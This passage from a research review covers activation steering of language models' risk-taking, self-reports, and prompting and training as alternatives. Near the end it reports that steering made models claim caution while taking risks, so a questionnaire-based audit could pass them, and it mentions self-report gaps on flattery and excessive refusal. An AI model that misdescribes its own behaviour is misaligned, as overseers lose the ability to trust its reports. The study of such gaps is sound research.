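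Emneby and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by predicting people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations on their names. They then replaced one person's value along the resulting direction with another's and checked whether the model's answer for the decade of birth changed to match. With unpenalised weights, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the penalty that steered best, it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained on the interventions themselves. Too large a penalty raised the error again. In a second, much smaller network, the unpenalised weights predicted held-out data ten times more accurately than the penalised ones but still had almost no effect.

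Sadeghi and Becker tested directions ranging from a discriminant, which adjusts for variation within each class, to the plain difference of averages. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that steered best were at least as close to the difference of averages as those that predicted best in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Earlier, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported that differences of averages classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression but had more effect on a model's outputs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an even earlier test in which the difference of averages was clearly better at steering models towards the truth.

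This can't explain Walsh and Barkett's result, since their vector was also a difference of averages. But theirs came from two kinds of situation, whereas Lee and colleagues' came from two kinds of decision. A model may represent an aspect of the situation without using it to decide. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found something similar in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke a truth-detecting direction into SAE features and compared the 100 features it relied on most with the 100 that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Only 12 were on both lists. Deleting shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that mattered only to the truth detector flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

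A model may also use a variable that is too entangled with other computations to adjust separately. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, found that 88% of the signal in the steering vector was shared with the computation the model needed for the task. Erasing the signal made the model less accurate, so the model was using it. But how confidently a readout flagged a case was uncorrelated with whether steering would help there (r = −0.002).

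Where the direction is added also matters. In Lee and colleagues' study, Gemma's bets were readable at layer 22, but adding the readout direction there had no effect. Gemma bet about 5% of its balance on a prompt that didn't ask it to set itself a goal, and 22% when the same prompt included that request. When they made a much larger change, copying the layer's activations from the prompt with the request into the one without it, Gemma bet only 7% to 8%.

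### Regression weights that did steer

Zhu and colleagues' vector is a set of regression weights, so on these arguments it might have predicted Gemma's preferences without affecting its choices. One reason it did better may be the Lasso penalty. If the coordinates were uncorrelated, Lasso would give each one a weight of

β = (|cov| − λ) / σ²

with the sign of the covariance, or zero if |cov| is no larger than λ. A coordinate that barely varies can't have a large covariance with anything, so Lasso removes it. In the two-component example above, a λ of 0.1 gives weights of 0.225 and 0. Emneby and colleagues tested only ridge, and real activations are correlated, so their results make this explanation plausible without confirming it.

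The raw-activation result from the gambling study is closer evidence because it concerns the same model, Gemma-2-9B, and penalised regression weights changed its bets there too. In both cases, the researchers also chose the layers by looking for the largest effect on behaviour, which adds information about control that a regression doesn't provide. A direction also only has to overlap with g to have some effect, so weights that match g poorly can still shift choices if the steering is strong enough, and Zhu and colleagues used strengths up to 900.

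The choice of layer suggests a less favourable explanation, that Zhu and colleagues' vector changes Gemma's answer without changing how it evaluates the gamble. Their vector worked best on choices at layer 39 of 42, where adding a vector can almost directly change whether Gemma answers "A" or "B". Lee and colleagues changed Gemma's bets most by adding their direction at layers 16 to 21, about halfway through the network. The tasks differ, and Gemma may compute its choice of letter in later layers than its bet. But if it evaluates risk in the middle layers in both tasks, a vector that works best at layer 39 probably acts too late to change that evaluation.

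## Does a model steered to take risks also say that it takes risks?

Asking a model how much risk it will take is far less work than running a set of behavioural tests, but it helps only if the model's answers match its behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the answers and actions of 11 models while varying each model's settings. In a card game, a model's stated intentions correlated with its play at 0.22 when both came up in the same conversation and at 0.12 when they came up in separate ones. Scores on a general personality questionnaire didn't predict play.

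One possible cause of such low correlations is that a questionnaire and a card game are different prompts, which may put the model in different states. With steering, an experimenter can make the same change to the activations in both cases. In their later steering study, Kocielnik and colleagues had a model answer a questionnaire and play a game in separate conversations, adding a vector at the same layers and the same standardised dose in each. If a single risk preference governs both, a vector that increases risk-taking in one should increase it in the other.

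### Two games and two questionnaires

In the Columbia Card Task, a player turns over cards from a set of 32, knowing how many are loss cards and how much each gain card adds and each loss card subtracts. A loss card carries a large penalty and ends the round, so each extra card raises both the possible gain and the chance of a loss. Kocielnik and colleagues used a version in which the player decides in advance how many cards to turn over. The model reads the details of a board and answers with a number from 0 to 32.

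The Balloon Analogue Risk Task poses a similar choice with unknown odds. Each pump of a balloon earns a little money, but the balloon bursts at some hidden point and wipes out everything it has earned. The model again answers with one number. The score for both games is

log P(more than half the maximum) − log P(half the maximum or less)

and a higher score counts as more risk-taking. This isn't quite risk preference in the strict sense, because the expected value changes with the number of cards. Suppose a board has one loss card, each gain card pays 10 points, and the player keeps any points won before the loss. If the loss card costs 250 points, a risk-neutral player has no reason to turn over more than 6 cards. If it costs 100 points, the limit is 21. Turning over 15 cards is therefore bold at the higher penalty and cautious at the lower one.

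Only one of the two questionnaires asks about risk. The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT) lists 30 activities, such as betting a day's income at the horse races or riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and respondents rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to do each one. In the BFI-44, a standard inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits, respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well 44 descriptions, such as "is talkative" and "worries a lot", fit them. Kocielnik and colleagues converted the BFI-44 ratings into a risk score based on the finding that people who take more risks tend to be high in extraversion and openness and low in neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness. A high BFI-44 score therefore means that the model's answers describe a personality associated with risk-taking in humans, not that the model reported taking risks.

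The questionnaires also differ in how easily a general tendency to answer with high numbers could raise the score. In the BFI-44, sixteen items are reverse-scored and three of the five traits count negatively, so most of the effect cancels out. DOSPERT has no reverse-scored items, so the whole effect would look like a greater willingness to take risks.

The scores cover only valid answers, as in the other studies that read answers from token probabilities. Numbers received nearly all of the probability on the questionnaires and 98% in the card game, but only about 4% in the balloon game, where the models rarely began with a bare number. The balloon scores therefore describe only a small share of what the models would have written.

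### Nine ways to build a vector

Kocielnik and colleagues used four open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. For each model, they built vectors using nine methods from four families.

| Family | Method | What it contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Task-Command | orders to take maximum risks in the game, against orders to be extremely cautious |
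| | Task-Intent | statements of intent to follow a gain-seeking strategy, against a loss-averse one |
| Own choices | Choice-Contrast | boards on which the model would turn over many cards, against boards on which it would turn over few |
| | Choice-Probe | the same split on more boards, with a fitted classifier instead of a difference of averages |
| Risk dispositions | Risk-Domains | a person who gambles, skydives or bends rules, against one who avoids such things |
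| | Thrill-Seeking | a person who craves excitement and novelty, against one who likes routine |
| | Risk-Persona | the model's own replies in a bold character, against its replies in a cautious one |
| Big Five profiles | OCEAN-Profile | descriptions of the risk-taker's personality that never mention risk, against their opposites |
| | OCEAN-Composed | the same profile, assembled from five single-trait vectors |

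The task instructions and own-choice vectors had separate versions for the card game and the balloon game. The five methods in the last two families describe a kind of person and mention neither game, so they are all called "trait vectors" here.

Kocielnik and colleagues ran each vector at doses of +1 and −1 and took the difference between the two scores as its effect. They repeated this under 20 conditions, which varied the layers, the wording used to build the vector, and an unrelated role given to the model, such as a makeup artist who reviews products. They divided each effect by the standard deviation of the effects of eight random directions in the same model. A vector passes only if its effect exceeds 3.5 of these standard deviations, the same threshold as before.

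This unit makes the models comparable. In the card game, effects varied ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral, and random directions also moved Qwen much further. The unit doesn't work well on DOSPERT, because the models that responded most to the built vectors weren't the ones that responded most to random ones. Kocielnik and colleagues call the DOSPERT results pooled across models the weakest in the study.

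### Trait vectors changed the answers, own-choice vectors changed the play

Each test in the table combines one method, one model, and one game or questionnaire. A test on a game counts only if the vector was built for that game or for neither game.

| Vectors | Games passed | Median effect on games | Questionnaires passed | Median effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 on BFI-44, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
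| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | almost none | 1.8 |
| Traits | 0 of 40 | 0.7 (risk), 0.4 (Big Five) | 31 of 40 | 6.6 (risk), 8.9 (Big Five) |

A vector built from descriptions of a risk-taker changed how the models described themselves but affected their play no more than random directions did. A vector built from the models' own play changed how they played, but its effect on their self-descriptions was no greater than that of random directions. Only task instructions changed both the models' play and their self-descriptions.

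Stronger steering didn't close the gap. Kocielnik and colleagues raised the dose to 8 for seven of the nine methods, including two from each trait family, and the trait vectors' average effect on play stayed between 0 and 1.3 units throughout. Some individual combinations passed at higher doses, but not all in the same direction. At doses of 3 and above, several trait vectors made a model bolder, almost always in the balloon game, while three of them made Qwen more cautious in the card game. A weak but general willingness to take risks should have shifted play in the same direction each time.

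The questionnaire results are more mixed than 31 passes out of 40 suggests. On DOSPERT, which asks about risky activities, Thrill-Seeking and OCEAN-Composed had clear effects in Llama and Ministral, but in Qwen and OLMo they had little effect or the opposite of the intended one. On the BFI-44, Risk-Persona raised all five traits, including conscientiousness, which should be lower in a risk-taker. Its score rose mainly because openness rose most. Some of the change in self-report therefore comes from a model agreeing with more descriptions of itself, and "steered to say that it takes risks" describes Llama and Ministral better than Qwen and OLMo.

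### The own-choice vectors belong to one game

The own-choice vectors have the largest effects in the study, but they hardly work outside the game they came from. Pooled over models and methods, they kept 7% of their effect in the other game (95% interval 3% to 13%). The balloon version of Choice-Contrast moved the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03. The card version moved the balloon score by 0.12 and the card score by 0.85, enough to raise the probability of turning over more than half the deck from 40% to 61%. In Gemma, too, directions for boldness in one gambling game often failed or had the opposite effect in another.

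This may be because of how the vectors are built. Kocielnik and colleagues ranked boards by how many cards the model would turn over and contrasted the top half with the bottom half. The two halves differ in the boards' odds and payoffs as well as in the model's response. Lee and colleagues corrected each bet for the player's balance and round number before comparing activations, but Kocielnik and colleagues did not correct for the board. The vector may therefore partly represent "this is a good board", which would lead even a risk-neutral player to turn over more cards. Such a signal would be of little use in a game without boards, and there would be no reason for it to change how the model describes itself.

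### Instructions to take risks, or to say large numbers

In both games the risky answer is the larger number. "Flip as many cards as possible", part of the text behind Task-Command, might therefore work by making the model give a large number. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 shortcut directions for surface features of the prompts. One contrasted orders to turn over many cards with orders to turn over few. Another contrasted orders to choose a large or a small number in everyday questions, such as how many copies to print. Others captured the rating format or agreement with the questionnaires' items.

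Steering with only the order to turn over many cards moved the card score by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for Task-Command. An instruction with no mention of risk thus made the models "take risks" more than an instruction to take maximum risks did.

Kocielnik and colleagues then removed the shortcuts from each vector before injecting it. For one shortcut direction q of length 1, the edited vector is

v' = v − (v · q) q

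which leaves nothing of v along q. With all 12 removed, the task instructions kept 32% of their effect on play (interval 18% to 47%) and the own-choice vectors kept 74% (69% to 80%). The 32% gives more weight to the more precise measurements, and a simple ratio of average effects comes out at 14%. On either figure, the edited task instructions never passed the test on play at any dose from 0.5 to 8. They did keep about 65% of their effect on the questionnaires.

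Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the task instructions only seemed to affect words and actions through a shared disposition. The removal may take out too much, though, because turning over many cards is how a player takes risks in this game, so a vector for boldness should overlap with a vector for turning over many cards. A fairer test would use a game in which the bold answer is the smaller number, such as one that asks how many cards to leave face down. A vector for boldness should then lower the number, and a vector for large numbers should raise it.

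### Separate at the start, entangled later

The vectors that change a model's answers mostly point in different directions from the vectors that change its play, which is evidence against a single disposition behind both. Kocielnik and colleagues measured the absolute cosine between each pair of vectors. It was about 0.41 higher on average when both vectors affected play, or both affected the questionnaires, than when the pair had one of each. The mixed pairs were close to perpendicular. The families a pair came from explained 60% of the variation in these cosines, and the model it came from explained less than 1%.

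A small overlap between vectors can still account for much of their effect. In one case, removing shortcuts shortened a task-instruction vector by only 5%, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.31 with the removed direction, but reduced its effect by 59%. The results of removing the overlap are therefore stronger evidence than its size. Removing the vector families that change questionnaire answers left the own-choice vectors with 92% of their effect on play, and removing the own-choice family left the task-instruction vectors with all of their effect on the questionnaires.

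Editing a vector before injection tests only what the vector contains. To test what the model does with the vector after injection, Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted the same directions from the activations at every layer and token as the model computed its answer. The losses were much larger than those from editing the vector.

| Vectors and outcome | Effect left after editing the vector | Effect left after editing the activations |
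|---|---|---|
| Task instructions, play | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices, play | 92% | 40% |
| Risk dispositions, questionnaires | 72% | 38% |
| Big Five profiles, questionnaires | 76% | 32% |

Here the removed directions came from other families that affect the same outcome. Vectors that start out separate seem to rely on some of the same later computation.

Part of that computation may just be producing a number. Subtracting the 12 shortcut directions from the activations eliminated steering's effect on the questionnaires, while subtracting 12 random directions left 99% of it. But the shortcut directions include those for rating formats and numbers, and subtracting them also changed the models' unsteered answers, so the models may have lost some of their ability to use a rating scale.

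One result doesn't fit a clean separation between how a model chooses and how it describes itself. Subtracting the own-choice directions from the activations left the task instructions with only 29% of their effect on the questionnaires. Kocielnik and colleagues report this result without interpreting it. It leaves open the possibility that something involved in choosing cards also plays a part when a model answers questions about itself.

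### What a steered model's word is worth

Kocielnik and colleagues could also steer the risk a model reported and the risk it took, either in the same direction or in opposite directions. They succeeded in 91% of cases when they aimed for the same direction and in 77% when they aimed for opposite directions. The success rate for opposite directions ranged from 69% in OLMo to 89% in Qwen. Making a model report less risk than it took was about as easy as making it report more. These rates exclude Qwen and OLMo on DOSPERT, where the trait vectors hadn't worked as intended. Including them lowers the rate for opposite directions to 70.5%.

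An auditor who relied on a questionnaire could therefore pass a model that claims to be cautious but takes risks when it plays. Producing such a model requires deliberate effort and access to its activations, so the rates measure what is possible, not how often models misdescribe themselves in ordinary use. Without steering, however, agreement between the answers and the play was no better than chance, and they pointed in opposite directions in 19 of 48 cases.

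Better questions may not make models' self-reports match their behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found that questions about a specific behaviour predicted it better than personality traits did, but partly because a model that has just considered a policy tends to adopt it. Giving the models characters to play made their self-descriptions more stable between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) replaced human personality items with 300 written for language models, on habits such as excessive refusal and flattering agreement. Self-reports still failed to track behaviour, except on wordiness.

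Ouyang and colleagues compared 50 models and found that those that called themselves risk-loving did take more risk. Their findings seem to conflict with these results, but both could hold. Training could make one model both take more risks than another and be more likely to say so, even if changing one of these tendencies within a model doesn't change the other. Self-reports might therefore help to rank unsteered models but fail to reflect the effect of steering one of them. The same caution applies to the reasons a model gives for an investment.

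### Why did Gemma's risk ratings change?

Zhu and colleagues built vectors from Gemma's choices between gambles, and these vectors changed both its choices and its ratings of real-world risks. If Gemma had followed the pattern in the four models above, the vectors would not have changed its ratings.

The simplest way to reconcile the two is that Gemma was describing the activities, not itself. Gemma had to rate "how risky this behavior is", while DOSPERT respondents rate how likely they would be to do it. Several activities appear in both, including bungee jumping, betting at the horse races and passing off someone else's work. A keen bungee jumper can rate the jump as extremely risky and still say she is extremely likely to do it, so a vector that lowered the riskiness rating would not necessarily raise the likelihood rating.

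The vectors also come from activations recorded at different moments. Zhu and colleagues recorded Gemma's while it judged how appealing a gamble was, and Kocielnik and colleagues recorded their model's just before it chose a number of cards. A direction for appeal could plausibly affect other judgements, such as how bad an activity sounds, but a direction for a large number of cards is much less likely to affect answers outside the game.

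But the ratings result may not need an explanation of this kind, because the vector that changed Gemma's choices and the one that changed its ratings came from different layers, each picked for its effect on that outcome. Kocielnik and colleagues used the same layers for choices and questionnaires. If they had picked a different layer for the questionnaires, some of their own-choice vectors might have passed that test too.

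The missing random control matters more for the ratings than for the choices. When Kocielnik and colleagues raised the dose of their random directions from 1 to 8, the disturbance to the questionnaires grew five- to ninefold, while the disturbance to the games grew two- to sevenfold. A strong push in any direction thus seems to shift ratings especially easily. Zhu and colleagues' vectors moved the ratings by different amounts, so the direction mattered, but it is unknown how much of the total shift came from the size of the push.

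The choice of layers is the most important of these explanations because it means that the two studies tested different things. An experiment could connect them by injecting the vector that changed Gemma's choices, at the same layer, while Gemma answers DOSPERT and again while it rates the danger of the same 30 activities. The experiment would also need to put random directions through the same procedure.

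### People have a similar gap

People also show a mismatch between what they say about risk and what they do, which makes one in a language model less surprising. *CogBench* (2024), which gave the balloon game to language models, quotes the game's inventors as finding that people's play correlated significantly with questionnaires about risk. Larger studies have found weaker links. Frey and colleagues (2017) gave people 39 measures of risk preference, made up of questionnaires, reports of how often they did risky things, and behavioural tasks. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* reports that correlations averaged between 0.08 and 0.20 within each kind of measure and between 0.03 and 0.13 across kinds.

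Yet Frey and colleagues also found a general factor of risk preference behind the 39 measures. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this factor accounted for 61% of the variance that their statistical model explained. Seven narrower factors, for areas such as health, money, traffic and choices between lotteries, accounted for the rest. Among people who retook the tests six months later, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85.

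Weak correlations and a reliable general factor can coexist because small common parts add up over many measures. If n measures have an average correlation of r, the reliability of their sum is about

n · r / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

For 39 measures with an average correlation of 0.10, this gives 0.81. The 39 measures together therefore indicate the general tendency fairly well, though any single one is a poor guide to it. Kocielnik and colleagues used two games and two questionnaires, which were too few to detect a common part of that size. Their test also required each vector to beat the random directions by a wide margin on each game separately.

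Some of the gap between people's self-reported and behavioural risk preferences is also measurement error. Behavioural tasks often give different results for the same person on different days, and *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found marked differences in stability across 358 measures of risk preference. But error can't account for all of the gap. If a task had a reliability of 0.5 and a questionnaire 0.85, a perfect underlying correlation would still produce an observed correlation of √(0.5 × 0.85), or about 0.65, far above what Frey and colleagues observed.

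Random error explains even less in the models, because Kocielnik and colleagues read exact probabilities, which are the same every time. They also added a vector to a model to see whether its answers and its bets moved together, which nobody can do with a person. Frey and colleagues instead compared people who already differed in how much risk they take. A general factor across people therefore doesn't imply that any one person has a single internal setting for risk. Similarly, even if someone found a general factor across models, a single vector might not be able to change it.

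## How does steering compare with prompting and training?

The simplest way to make a language model cautious is to write "be cautious" in the prompt. A developer can also train caution into the weights using examples. Steering takes more work than a prompt and lasts only while the experimenter keeps adding the vector, so it needs some advantage over both methods. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) claim in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* that steering controls a model's risk aversion more finely than prompting does and has fewer side effects on the rest of its reasoning. Their evidence comes from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the model that Zhu and colleagues steered.

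### From 131,072 features to one

The vector comes from a sparse autoencoder that Google DeepMind had already trained on Gemma, which represents the residual stream at layer 20 as 131,072 features. Chen and colleagues listed 46 economic topics, such as leverage, monetary policy and risk aversion, and looked for features that respond to each. The usual method instead labels each feature from the texts that activate it most, which produces many labels about cooking or sport.

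1. GPT writes short phrases that a financial journalist might use about each topic.
2. Gemma reads the phrases, and the experimenter records each feature's average activation on each topic.
3. For each feature, subtract its average over all 46 topics, set negative results to zero, and turn the rest into shares that add up to 1.
4. Multiply the feature's activation on a topic by its share for that topic, and assign the feature to the topic with the highest product.
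5. Drop features whose shares are spread over roughly ten topics or more. Within each topic, keep the highest-scoring features until they make up 80% of the total score.

Suppose a feature has an average activation of 6 on phrases about risk aversion, 3 on phrases about hedging and 0 on everything else. Its average over the 46 topics is about 0.2, and its shares are 67% for risk aversion and 33% for hedging. The scores are then about 4 and 1, so the procedure assigns the feature to risk aversion. It kept 7,278 features, or 5.6% of the total.

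Chen and colleagues needed only one of the features associated with risk aversion to steer it. They chose one that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, labels "avoidance and caution in various contexts", and added its direction d, multiplied by a dose α, at every token of the prompt. The label describes an attitude, which is an improvement on Zhu and colleagues' word lists, where most of the risk words referred to the topic of danger. But caution "in various contexts" is broader than a dislike of uncertainty when expected values are equal.

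### Stocks or Treasuries

In the main experiment, Gemma chooses between a fund that tracks the S&P 500, described as "higher risk, potentially higher return", and US Treasuries, described as low in both risk and return. It answers "1" for the fund or "2" for Treasuries, and Chen and colleagues measure the probabilities of the two digits. They increase Gemma's risk aversion either with the vector or with an added instruction to be 10%, 20%, 30% and so on more risk-averse than usual.

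Both the vector and the instructions made Treasuries more likely, but the probability rose gradually with the vector and in abrupt jumps with the instructions. The same happened with a choice between a technology start-up and a municipal bond fund. The jumps also appeared in GPT-5.5, a much larger model from OpenAI, and they persisted when the instructions varied only between −10% and +10%. A dose calibrated on the original question had nearly the same effect on two rewordings of it, although both rewordings kept the same assets in the same order.

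Chen and colleagues looked for side effects by comparing Gemma's features with and without an instruction to be 100% more risk-averse and adding up the changes within each topic. Risk aversion rose most, but other topics also changed, including passive investing and beta, a measure of how strongly an investment moves with the market. The largest side effect was about half the size of the intended change.

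They then asked two questions whose answers shouldn't depend on attitude to risk. One asks for a choice between two equally risky projects with net present values (profits in today's money) of $12 million and $7 million. The other asks whether bond prices rise or fall when interest rates increase. Gemma still answered both correctly at every vector strength they tried, but some of the instructions made it choose the worse project or get the bond question wrong. On the project question, the instruction reduced the activation of the concepts "capital budgeting" and "cost of capital" and increased that of "beta" and "hedging".

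Asking the model what it considered would not reliably catch such side effects. In a separate test on news articles, Chen and colleagues had Gemma forecast 14 economic variables and divide 100 points among the topics it considered relevant. They compared the points with a measure of how much each topic's features had influenced the forecast. The two correlated to some extent for most variables, but the correlation was not statistically significant for four, including the interest rates on Treasury bills and AAA bonds.

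### Is the comparison fair?

Several features of the design favour the vector. The objections below are inferences from that design, and Chen and colleagues don't test them.

To begin with, the two scales of strength mean different things. "20% more risk-averse" has no agreed meaning, even for a person. With the vector, a strength of 20% means the dose that should move the probability of the safe option 20% of the way from its starting value to certainty. In the notation of the earlier section on reading and steering, where g lists how sensitive the answer is to each activation, that dose is

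α = (logit(target) − logit(start)) / (g · d)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose Gemma chooses Treasuries 20% of the time and each unit of dose raises the log-odds by 0.02. A strength of 50% aims for a probability of 60%. The log-odds must rise from −1.39 to 0.41, so the dose is about 90. Equal steps in strength thus aim for equal steps in probability, and much of the smoothness follows from the calibration.

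An experimenter could also calibrate prompts by testing a few hundred instructions, from "slightly prefer safety" to "avoid all risk", and keeping the ones that produce results near 30%, 40% and so on. The vector would still allow finer adjustment, because its strength can change by any amount while a prompt changes in whole words. But this advantage would probably be smaller than the percentage scale suggests.

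The formula also makes almost any direction look effective. If a random direction made Treasuries less likely, g · d would be negative, so the dose would be too, and the probability would still rise towards the target, at least for small pushes. Chen and colleagues describe *increasing* the caution feature's activation to get more caution, which is some evidence that it does better than a random direction, but they don't report a random-direction control calibrated in the same way.

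Chen and colleagues measure side effects with the same SAE that supplied the vector. Adding d at the layer the SAE was trained on should mostly raise the one feature that d belongs to, because the SAE learned to treat that direction as that feature. The measurement misses any effects the vector has in later layers, whereas an instruction changes activations from the first layer on, so its side effects can already show up at the SAE's layer. An SAE trained on a later layer would make the comparison fairer. The 7,278 features also leave out everything outside economics, such as a preference for a particular digit or a reluctance to answer.

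Even within economics, a change in activation may have no effect on the choice. The words "risk-averse" will probably activate other financial concepts in a model, whether or not those concepts affect its choice. For the forecasts, Chen and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by the answer's sensitivity to that feature, but for the side effects they report only activation. Some of the leakage may also be part of the preference itself, since an investor who becomes more cautious has good reason to consider how strongly a fund moves with the market.

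The two control questions would be more convincing if the prompt and the vector had first been matched to have equal effects on the investment choice. Suppose a given steering strength raises the probability of choosing Treasuries from 50% to 90%, a shift of 2.2 in log-odds. If Gemma would otherwise choose the better project with 99.9% probability, an equal shift towards the worse one lowers that only to 99.1%. The vector could therefore shift the model towards the wrong answer without changing its decision, while a stronger instruction would change it. No steering strength corresponds to the instruction to be "100% more risk-averse", because reaching a probability of 100% would require infinite strength.

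Another possible explanation for the errors under prompting is that Gemma linked caution with the second option, which is the cautious answer in both investment questions. In the project question, "2" is wrong, and an instruction to be more cautious led Gemma to choose it. In the bond question, "2" is right, and the error was probably a move from "2" to "1", because the side effects that Chen and colleagues show for that question come from an instruction to be 100% *less* risk-averse. The name of the worse project, "Project Beta", may also have contributed, since beta was one of the concepts that the instruction activated. Swapping the options and renaming the projects would test both possibilities.

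### Matching the strengths on news

Chen and colleagues also tried to make Gemma less optimistic when it labels company news as good or bad for the stock price, and the published figures allow a rough comparison between steering and prompting. Without steering, Gemma labelled 67.6% of about two million Reuters alerts as positive. A vector for positive sentiment changed this share gradually, from 58.4% at a dose of −100 to 77.4% at +100. Instructions to be less optimistic cut the share to 0.2% or less, and instructions to be more optimistic raised it to between 83% and 93%.

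They then simulated a portfolio that buys shares with positive labels and bets against shares with negative ones. Its Sharpe ratio, the return per unit of volatility, was 4.24 without steering. Making Gemma less optimistic with the vector raised the ratio to 4.51, while the two most extreme prompts reduced it to 0.28 and 1.67.

The prompt at +50 (83.2% positive) and the vector at +100 (77.4%) are fairly close in strength. On the day of the news, shares with positive labels beat shares with negative labels by an average of 2.4 percentage points under the prompt and 2.2 under the vector. The gap tends to widen as fewer alerts are labeled negative, so this difference doesn't show that prompting works better, but it does show that the labels were still informative under the prompt. There is no similar comparison on the pessimistic side, because none of the instructions made Gemma slightly less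 optimistic, which was the purpose of the exercise. That failure is the study's best evidence that steering gives finer control than prompting.

### One feature that steers and a readout that doesn't

Lee and colleagues also worked with SAE features of Gemma-2-9B, but adding their readout direction barely changed the model's bets. Both results can be true because the studies chose their directions differently. Lee and colleagues combined 200 features, weighted by how well they predicted the bets, and a feature can predict a bet without influencing it. Chen and colleagues used the direction that a single feature, one that responds to caution, adds to the residual stream.

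The studies also set the dose differently. The effect of steering is roughly the dose times g · v. Lee and colleagues limited the dose to a few per cent of the normal length of the activations. Chen and colleagues first measured the effect per unit of dose and then adjusted the dose to match, so a direction with a tenth of the effect per unit would have received ten times the dose.

The task may also have helped, because the investment question prints "higher risk" and "low risk" beside the options, and a push towards caution could work through those words. In the slot machine task, the model had to name an amount, and the prompt didn't label any amount as cautious. Testing the caution feature on the slot machine task, at Lee and colleagues' doses and against their random directions, would show whether it makes the model more cautious even when the options aren't labelled.

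### Training a model to match a person

A financial adviser needs to fit its advice to each client, so making a model more cautious for everyone is of limited use. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct could adapt to 400 invented people, each with a short biography. The models labelled men and young people risk-loving more often than women and older people, which is plausible. But Llama called 94.5% of the women and only 24.5% of the men risk-averse, which looks more like a stereotype than a reading of the biographies. When the models had to choose between gambles and sure amounts on a person's behalf, the differences nearly vanished. In the prospect-theory formula fitted to Llama's choices, the exponent for gains was 1.218 when it chose for men and 1.219 when it chose for women.

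To fix this, Liu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not. Each pair here contained a statement that fits a person's attitude to risk, such as finding risky bets thrilling, and one that doesn't. For a fitting statement p and an ill-fitting one n, DPO minimises

−log σ( b · [ log(π(p)/π_ref(p)) − log(π(n)/π_ref(n)) ] )

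where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under the original model, b is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training makes the fitting statement more likely relative to the other than it was at the start. The models had supplied the attitude labels themselves in the first test, so the training in effect taught them to apply their own stereotypes more consistently.

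Liu and colleagues then fitted the formula to choices made on behalf of new people of four types. They report that the parameters moved in the desired direction for all four types, mainly the multiplier λ and the exponent β in the value of a loss, −λ · x^β. Because λ and β can offset each other, the table shows their combined effect for Llama, calculated from the published averages. The last column assumes that an even chance gets a weight of one half.

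| Type of person | Weight of a $100 loss relative to a $100 gain | Value of an even chance of losing $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bold about gains and losses | 0.31 before, 0.18 after | −$54 before, −$57 after |
| Bold about gains, cautious about losses | 0.39 before, 0.38 after | −$55 before, −$53 after |
| Cautious about gains, bold about losses | 0.30 before, 0.15 after | −$56 before, −$58 after |
| Cautious about gains and losses | 0.28 before, 0.37 after | −$56 before, −$54 after |

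The middle column supports the claim of improvement. After training, losses weigh about twice as much for the two types who should be cautious about them as for the two who should be bold. These weights are still far below the 2.25 of the students in the 1992 study.

The last column contradicts the claim. A chooser who values an even chance of losing $100 at less than −$50 is risk-averse, and training made the bold types *more* risk-averse about pure losses and the cautious types less so. The contradiction arises because a large β means caution about losses in prospect theory, but Liu and colleagues treat it as a sign of boldness. When β is above 1, each additional dollar lost hurts more than the last, so a sure loss of $50 is preferable to an even chance of losing $100. The multiplier λ does not affect a choice between two losses.

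The training did not lower either model's average score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Llama scored 67.9% before training and 68.0% after, and OLMo stayed at 61.6%.

In the version published at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) add the Risk Disparity Score, a metric for whether a model's answers show a degree of risk aversion that suits the person. They also try in-context learning, which teaches through examples in the prompt. They now conclude more narrowly that DPO can improve the parameters related to losses. If the score counts a large β as boldness, the same objection applies to it.

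Wang and colleagues use DPO to train models directly on lottery choices that follow a chosen utility function, rather than on statements or personas. The model trained on the most risk-seeking function scored highest for self-reported financial risk-taking on the DOSPERT questionnaire, with limited change in other areas of life. It also gave the activities the lowest risk ratings. Training, like Zhu and colleagues' vectors, can therefore change how risky a model rates activities as well as how much risk it accepts.

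### Training the vector instead of the model

A vector can also be trained. The experimenter freezes the model's weights and adjusts only the vector until the steered output matches a set of examples. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares one such method, RePS, with prompting and with vectors that need no training, on personality, sentiment and language concepts. The paper's combined score is a harmonic mean, so it falls sharply if any one component is poor.

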